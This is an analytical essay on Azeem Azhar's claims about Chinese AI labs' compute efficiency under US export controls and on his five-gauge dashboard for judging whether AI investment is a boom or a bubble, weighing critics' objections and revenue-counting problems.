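Every lab told Azhar and Petrovic that it lacked computing power. They estimate that the American AI industry had three times as much usable computing power as China's in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, roughly matches an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of them this year, while Nvidia had shipped an estimated 7 million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025.

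At the end of 2025 Chinese labs had about as much computing power as American labs had two years earlier. They may use half of it to serve customers, which would leave them with roughly what American labs had for training in mid-2023. Azhar and Petrovic apply the Chinchilla scaling law, which relates a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and calculate that Chinese models should be at least two years behind American ones. DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, puts it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic therefore calculate that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power as the scaling law predicts. Azhar's newsletter calls this an "efficiency moat", a cost advantage that protects a business from its rivals.

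They attribute it largely to a mix of rivalry and openness. Cities compete to host the leading companies, and beating a lab in Shanghai or Hangzhou can matter more than catching up with San Francisco. Azhar told Krugman that mayors act almost like venture capitalists and that the labs see themselves as competing with each other. He said they don't talk about American labs the way Americans talk about China. One of his companions found camp beds at a lab for researchers who didn't go home.

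Yet most of the labs publish their methods. In May 2024 DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already processed, cutting the memory needed for that record by more than 93%. Within about a year Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Ant Group were using it too. The main exception to this openness is ByteDance, which has far more money, computing power and users than the others.

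The Chinese labs pass the savings on to customers through low prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro costs $0.43 per million tokens of input and $0.87 per million of output. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Azhar and Petrovic consider comparable in some respects, costs about 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output. Azhar and Petrovic compare the Chinese labs to Toyota, which learned to make cars cheaply and well because steel and capital were scarce in Japan.

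War on the Rocks agrees that market competition drives Chinese AI as much as the state does, but describes price wars that destroy profit margins across the industry. Azhar and Petrovic cite higher gross margins, 50% at Z.ai and 70% on MiniMax's sales to businesses, though they admit that the MiniMax figure may not apply to the whole company. If actual margins are lower, some of the price difference comes from investor subsidies rather than efficiency.

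### Where the efficiency comes from

The four-to-sevenfold estimate uses the 2022 Chinchilla law as its baseline and assumes that training has become no more efficient since then. But American labs have also found better methods. The estimate therefore measures how far Chinese labs have improved on an old formula, rather than the lead over American labs that would be a moat.

One of the inputs is also doubtful. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China was using about 9,000 trillion tokens a month by February 2026, compared with about 4,000 trillion at the main Western suppliers. The editor of the Chinese translation notes that this is 300 trillion a day, while China's National Data Administration reported a little over 140 trillion a day for March. The official figure would make China's total roughly equal to the Western one. If the official figure is right, Chinese labs may spend less of their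 computing power on customers and more on training, and they would be less efficient than the essay suggests. They would also be less efficient than it suggests if the estimate leaves out smuggled chips.

It is also hard to tell how much the export controls caused Chinese labs' focus on efficiency. Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285 billion for American ones, so Chinese labs would have had to economise even if Nvidia had been free to sell them any chip. Brookings attributes the focus on efficiency to limited capital and Beijing's policy priorities as well as to limited computing power. The early controls also didn't keep all of Nvidia's AI chips out of China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and DeepSeek's parent company was among several that had stockpiled better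 chips before the controls began. DeepSeek put the cost of one V3 training run at $5.6 million. The World Economic Forum (2025) wrongly applies this figure to R1, the model DeepSeek later built on V3, which made the company famous in January 2025.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a lab benefit from computing power that somebody else paid for. That benefit would look like efficiency in Azhar and Petrovic's calculation. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one of several factors. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of the narrowing it explains.

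Azhar called the Chinese developers "Claude-pilled" for their preference for Claude, which he treats as a sign that American models are still better at the margin. Lambert (2026), in *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, uses the same term, but he was on the same trip, so his account is hardly independent. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians who used Claude Code to build their own models. This means that some of the work behind China's efficient models came from an American one.

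Anthropic disagrees with Azhar about the controls and calls them "incredibly successful". It competes with the Chinese labs, so it has an interest in the answer, but the computing shortage it points to is real. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing last year as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concludes that Chinese labs have learned to manage the scarcity, though adapting their models to domestic chips takes engineering time.

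The two views conflict less than they seem to. Azhar and Petrovic accept that the controls constrain Chinese research; the translator added the claim that the policy was ineffective. Azhar and Petrovic think the constraint has produced a competitor suited to the next stage of the market, in which companies run huge numbers of AI agents and care about the cost of each one. The controls could hold back China's best models while helping its cheap ones sell.

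A better test began in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that Chinese labs had relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres outside China, and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American labs moved to block all three that month. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports a new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by the labs. Azhar had expected something similar, predicting on 10 November that Nvidia would "have its wings clipped", along with the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an efficiency moat evidently doesn't protect a company from losing its suppliers.

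Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could now reach nine months. That is well above DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months but only one month more than CAISI's estimate. If the lag stays near nine months through 2027 with all three sources restricted, Azhar will have been largely right that the efficiency is home-grown. If the lag grows towards the two years that his calculation first implied, much of the efficiency was probably borrowed.

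## How he measures the AI economy

Investment on a scale few industries have matched has given American AI companies computing power that Chinese labs lack. In September 2025 Azhar set out to judge whether this spending was a boom or a bubble, and he has tracked the industry's sales and investment since.

### Five gauges

In Exponential View's *Is AI a bubble?* (2025), Azhar defines a bubble as a fall in share prices of at least 50% from their peak that lasts five years or more, along with a drop of about half in investment in productive assets. Because that test can't be applied until long after the peak, he uses a looser description for the present, in which prices and investment climb quickly while valuations drift away from what the assets can realistically earn. A boom can look the same early on, but its earnings eventually catch up with valuations.

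To tell the two apart in real time, he compares AI with earlier booms on five gauges, which he likens to a pilot's instruments. Each can read green, amber or red. The doubling times for railways and telecoms below are calculated from his annual growth rates of 22% and 16%.

| Gauge | What it measures | Earlier booms | AI, September 2025 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic strain | AI capital expenditure as a share of GDP | US railways 4%, telecoms 1% | 0.9% | Green |
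| Industry strain | Capital expenditure divided by revenue | Railways 2, telecoms almost 4 | 6 | Amber |
| Revenue momentum | Years for revenue to double | Railways 3.5, telecoms 4.7 | About 1 | Green |
| Valuation heat | Share prices divided by yearly earnings | Railways 20, Nasdaq at the dot-com peak 72 | 32 | Green |
| Funding quality | Who provides the money, and on what terms | Railways and telecoms deep in debt | Large companies' own cash, for now | "Greenish" |

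Azhar rates economic strain as green up to 1% of GDP, amber up to 2% and red above that. He expected capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) on data centres to be about $370 billion worldwide in 2025, with perhaps 70% of it in the United States. He concedes that the railway comparison is too favourable to AI, because a track lasts for decades while a chip is useful for training models for perhaps three years.

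Industry strain is the amount companies invest for each dollar of AI revenue. He estimated 2025 revenue at $60 billion, against $370 billion of investment, which gives a ratio of about 6.2. In the podcast version, Exponential View's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025), he used $400 billion of investment, which raises the ratio to 6.7, with revenue covering 15% of investment. Both ratios are well above the peaks of the railway and telecoms booms, yet he scored the gauge amber. The gauge would have given no warning of the 1873 crash, because the railways' ratio was green just before it.

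He puts more weight on revenue momentum, because revenue stalled in both earlier booms. Before the crashes, that revenue had been growing much more slowly than AI revenue, which he expected to roughly double in 2025.

He measures valuation heat by the price/earnings ratio of the Nasdaq, and would call 50 to 60 frothy. But the Nasdaq mostly reflects profitable listed companies, so the ratio is a weak guide to the valuations of private ones such as OpenAI. He also sets aside the "Buffett indicator", the value of the stock market relative to GDP, which was high enough to worry many investors. He argues that GDP misses some of the gains from technology and that big technology companies earn much of their money abroad.

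Azhar judges funding quality himself, by weighing several factors together. Morgan Stanley expected $2.9 trillion of spending on data centres between 2025 and 2028, and the largest cloud companies could pay for about half of it from their own cash. Much of the rest would be debt. Azhar would worry if internal cash covered less than a quarter of the spending. He was already uneasy about CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and depended on two customers for its revenue.

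The scoring rule has become more lenient. In the original essay, two red gauges meant a bubble and "time to sell up". Two months later, according to *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs* (Nolan, 2025), zero or one red meant a boom, two meant caution and three or more meant a bubble. The essay had attributed the telecoms and dot-com crashes to two red gauges each, so under the new rule both would have rated only caution. But in *Markets & Investment*, a page on his website from about February 2026, Azhar writes that at least three gauges were red before every bubble he has studied, including telecoms, so he has presumably rescored them.

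In November 2025 industry strain did turn red, partly because his team replaced forecast revenue with actual sales over the previous 12 months. Valuation heat and funding quality had moved to amber. By February there were no reds and two ambers, and industry strain had dropped from 6.1 to 4.7. Azhar expected it to fall below 3 by the second quarter. In a February essay, *Everyone’s looking for a bubble. No one sees the stampede*, he argued that the real danger was investing too little.

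### Counting a dollar once

Two of the gauges depend on AI revenue. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) found published estimates from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. Some of that 40-fold range comes from counting different things, but double counting can also inflate a total. If a customer pays OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI pays Microsoft 60 cents of it to run the servers, adding both companies' sales gives $1.60. Azhar told Krugman that his team counts only the customer's dollar.

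In June 2026 he and four colleagues published the results in *The State of the AI Economy*. According to Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, they built financial models of more than 1,000 firms, traced revenue to company filings and then removed revenue that had been counted more than once. Differences in how companies record sales make this harder. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* reports that when customers buy tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share of the sale, while Anthropic records the full price.

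The report put revenue over the previous 12 months at $110 billion and the run rate, which scales current sales up to a full year, at $175 billion. Dubach counted $63–73 billion of well-documented revenue from businesses alone, so a total of $110 billion including consumers is plausible.

On 10 November Azhar gave new figures for October: $188 billion of trailing revenue and a run rate of $345 billion, 4.2 times that of a year earlier. If q is the quarterly growth rate, then

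(1 + q)⁴ = 4.2, so q = 4.2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.43

or 43% a quarter. At that steady pace, trailing revenue should be about 55% of the run rate, which it is. The two figures are therefore consistent with each other, though they come from the same count and could share its errors.

Anthropic's growth had slowed from 147% a quarter to 45%, and he defended the company by arguing that it had only fallen back in line with the market's 43%. But the 43% is an average over a year. His team's estimates of the market rose from $175 billion in June to $345 billion in October, which is growth of about 66% a quarter. Either the market was growing faster than Anthropic by the autumn, or his team had revised its estimates upward in between.

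In February, Azhar put AI revenue for December 2025 at $13.8 billion, or $166 billion a year. His November figures imply an annual rate of only about $100 billion for the same month. The fall in industry strain that he celebrated in February was probably based on a more generous count of revenue than the one he uses now.

No full reading of the dashboard after February has been found, but company accounts allow a rough update. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds up capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: $376 billion in 2025 and $497 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out other builders, but for 2025 it is close to Azhar's own figure. In the year to June the four companies spent at least $480 billion, assuming their spending rose during 2025. Dividing that by $110 billion of revenue gives a ratio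 above 4, so on this measure his forecast of less than 3 was wrong. By the autumn the ratio had fallen to a little above 3, so it moved in the direction he predicted, but more slowly.

Economic strain has worsened. In the third quarter the four companies were spending at a rate of $808 billion a year. In 2025 Azhar had forecast that worldwide spending would be $800 billion in 2030. If 60–70% of the four companies' spending is in the United States, that share equals between 1.5% and 1.8% of American GDP, which is well into the amber range.

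### The argument over a bubble

Krugman objected that final demand for AI equals about half a percent of American GDP, while AI-related companies make up roughly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. The mismatch is slightly larger, because about a third of the revenue comes from outside the United States. Azhar replied that share prices reflect future earnings, and that these companies already have a high share of current earnings. He added that railways were 60% of the American stock market in 1900. They had reached that share only after several busts. He also cited a study of 23,000 American stocks in which two thirds of the returns came from about 30 companies, most of them built on general-purpose technologies. This evidence shows that a few winners can justify a large share of the market, but not that investors can pick them in advance or are paying the right price today.

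Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, worries more about profit. In October 2025 he co-wrote an article calling AI "the third bubble of our century", as *Is the AI industry in a bubble?* recounts. His 2026 follow-up, *Updating our AI bubble call*, reports that AI-related shares had since risen by about 25%, but finds that the gap between profitability and both spending and valuations had widened. Azhar usually answers that "honest customer revenues" get an industry through. He told Krugman that revenue roughly covered the depreciation on the past year's investment, but would have to double repeatedly to keep up. Bernstein's point mostly still holds, because AI companies also have to pay for staff and electricity, and none of the five gauges directly measures whether they make a profit.

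Ed Zitron is blunter. In *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026), he treats "the AI bubble" as a fact and calls generative AI's effect on the world economy dubious. Sceptics have good reason to distrust annualised figures, which can project a year of sales from one strong month. The figures are also easily misread. A summary on the website of CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, wrongly presents the June report's $175 billion run rate as a forecast of revenue for 2026. Azhar reduces the problem by also publishing trailing revenue, which in October was 46% lower than the run rate.

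Another objection is that models are getting cheaper, so customers will spend less and the data centres will stand idle. The June report responds that each 10% fall in the price of a token raises usage by 12–18%. Revenue would therefore grow by about 1–6% with each such fall. The lower end leaves little margin, and usage may rise less in response to price cuts once companies have automated the easiest tasks.

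Optimists say that even a bust leaves something useful behind, as the railway manias left tracks, and the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI’s double bubble trouble* asks whether AI would do the same. Azhar estimates that about a third of the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure goes on chips that age quickly, and the rest on buildings, power and cooling that last for two or three decades. Short-lived chips might even impose discipline, he suggests, because they can't conceal a bad business for long, though their owners would still lose the money.

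AI shares were already falling when the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and the Nasdaq 100 then had its worst day since March 2020. Azhar called it a "flight to quality, not a collapse" and named the neoclouds, specialist companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, as the weak link. He had told Krugman in June that funding quality was worse than nine months earlier, but that any trouble would be confined to particular firms. Bond yields seem to support his view of the neoclouds. Most of CoreWeave's debt carries 7% interest, but buyers of its newer bonds want 15–16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

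Some of the best evidence against Azhar comes from his own team. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three quarters of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical buildout ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. AI shares two traits with the busts: investors can buy companies focused purely on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. Unlike the busts, AI has attracted customers in time. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue must grow by 64% a year to also cover those that companies have committed to build over the next two years, and it is currently growing far faster than that. Even so, a bust rate of three in four is hard to reconcile with Azhar's February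 statement that "we are nowhere close".

His AI investments and the research he sells to investors also give him a commercial interest in the answer. In the original bubble essay he offered consultations to investors and company executives. On his website he tells boards that the right response to a stampede is "acceleration" and invites them to book him. This doesn't make his figures wrong, and sceptics sell their work too (Zitron charges $70 a year). But he chooses the gauges, sets the thresholds and can change the scoring rule, so outsiders should give more weight to the revenue figures than to the gauges' colours.

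Azhar's *New York Times* article of 17 November is about who will pay for the boom. That remains an open question even if he is right about everything else, because the revenue investors need to avoid losses has to come out of somebody's budget.

### Productivity and work

AI spending is so far a small part of most budgets. DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, quotes the June report calling AI "a rounding error" in the accounts of even the highest corporate spenders. Azhar told Krugman about 30 finance businesses in New York that all planned to spend more on AI next year, though none could point to even a 0.1% improvement from what it had already spent.

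Azhar interprets this as a sign that companies are still learning to use AI. He argues that the first $100 million a company spends on AI goes on making mistakes, and that American productivity took off only after half of companies had electrified. The share of S&P 500 companies that report a measurable result from an AI project has risen from 13% in his February figures to just under 30% in June, though he admits executives are under pressure to report one. Some results are also tiny. Norway's sovereign wealth fund saves $17–32 million a year by automating the monitoring of its portfolio, which is less than 0.002% of its $2 trillion in assets.

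The finance firms' plans fit his explanation, but they would look the same if executives were simply afraid of being left behind. The analogy with electricity can't show which explanation is right, because it allows for decades of disappointing results. A useful test would be whether the firms that started earliest outperform the others.

Azhar looks at revenue per employee to get a sense of what reorganised companies might achieve. It is about $400,000 at a firm like McKinsey and $2–2.5 million at Meta or Google. At Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models, it is closer to $7 million, and at Anthropic it is nearly $10 million.

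Krugman pointed out that New Jersey's oil refineries also have enormous revenue per worker, because they consist almost entirely of equipment. He asked what the figures would look like per dollar of capital. Azhar answered that Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars rather than hundreds and had made a quarterly profit ahead of schedule, but that nobody outside the company knew how much of the capital went into developing the next model.

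Azhar's rule of counting each dollar once could also be applied to revenue per employee, which includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers. If Anthropic paid 60 cents of each dollar for servers, as in his OpenAI example, its $10 million per employee would fall to $4 million. Mercor's experts are mostly contractors, who presumably don't count as employees. The AI companies may well be unusually productive, but these figures overstate the difference. They also don't show much about how AI affects jobs elsewhere. Azhar reports that Bank of America's coding tools save the equivalent of 2,000 full-time engineers, which could mean 2,000 fewer jobs or much more software.

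### Electricity and computing power

Azhar thinks the main limit on AI's growth is physical. The 2025 essay cites a McKinsey projection that AI will need 156 gigawatts of new electrical capacity by 2030, as much as the grids of Spain and Portugal combined. In February he estimated that 11–14 gigawatts of data-centre capacity were ready for AI, with another 40–50 in the queue. A data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, and in parts of Europe a grid connection can take seven to ten years.

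Demand for computing power has outgrown what companies planned for. They designed much of this infrastructure for chatbots, whose answers use a few hundred tokens, but an agent that plans its work and starts sub-agents can use tens of thousands. Azhar reports that Microsoft has rationed computing power between its cloud customers and its own products, and that Amazon's cloud business lost a $10 million contract because it couldn't guarantee capacity. Nvidia's A100 chips are still in use after six years, twice as long as he expects a chip to be useful for training the newest models. If old chips keep bringing in revenue for that long, depreciation is a smaller threat than the bubble essay suggested.

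By June he was also wondering whether capital might run short. Technology companies may want to invest another few trillion dollars by 2030, and the US Treasury already borrows about $2 trillion a year. Krugman replied that a shortage should push up real interest rates, which were around 2%, compared with 4% at the height of the 1990s technology boom.

Shortages protect the industry from overbuilding for a while, but they also limit the revenue it needs. They can mislead investors too, because customers who fear running short may reserve more capacity than they will use. Warren and Gildea note that buyers can still cut chip orders that haven't been delivered. A data centre begun in February 2026 will open between August 2027 and early 2029, and it is hard to predict from the queues of 2026 how many customers will be waiting for it.
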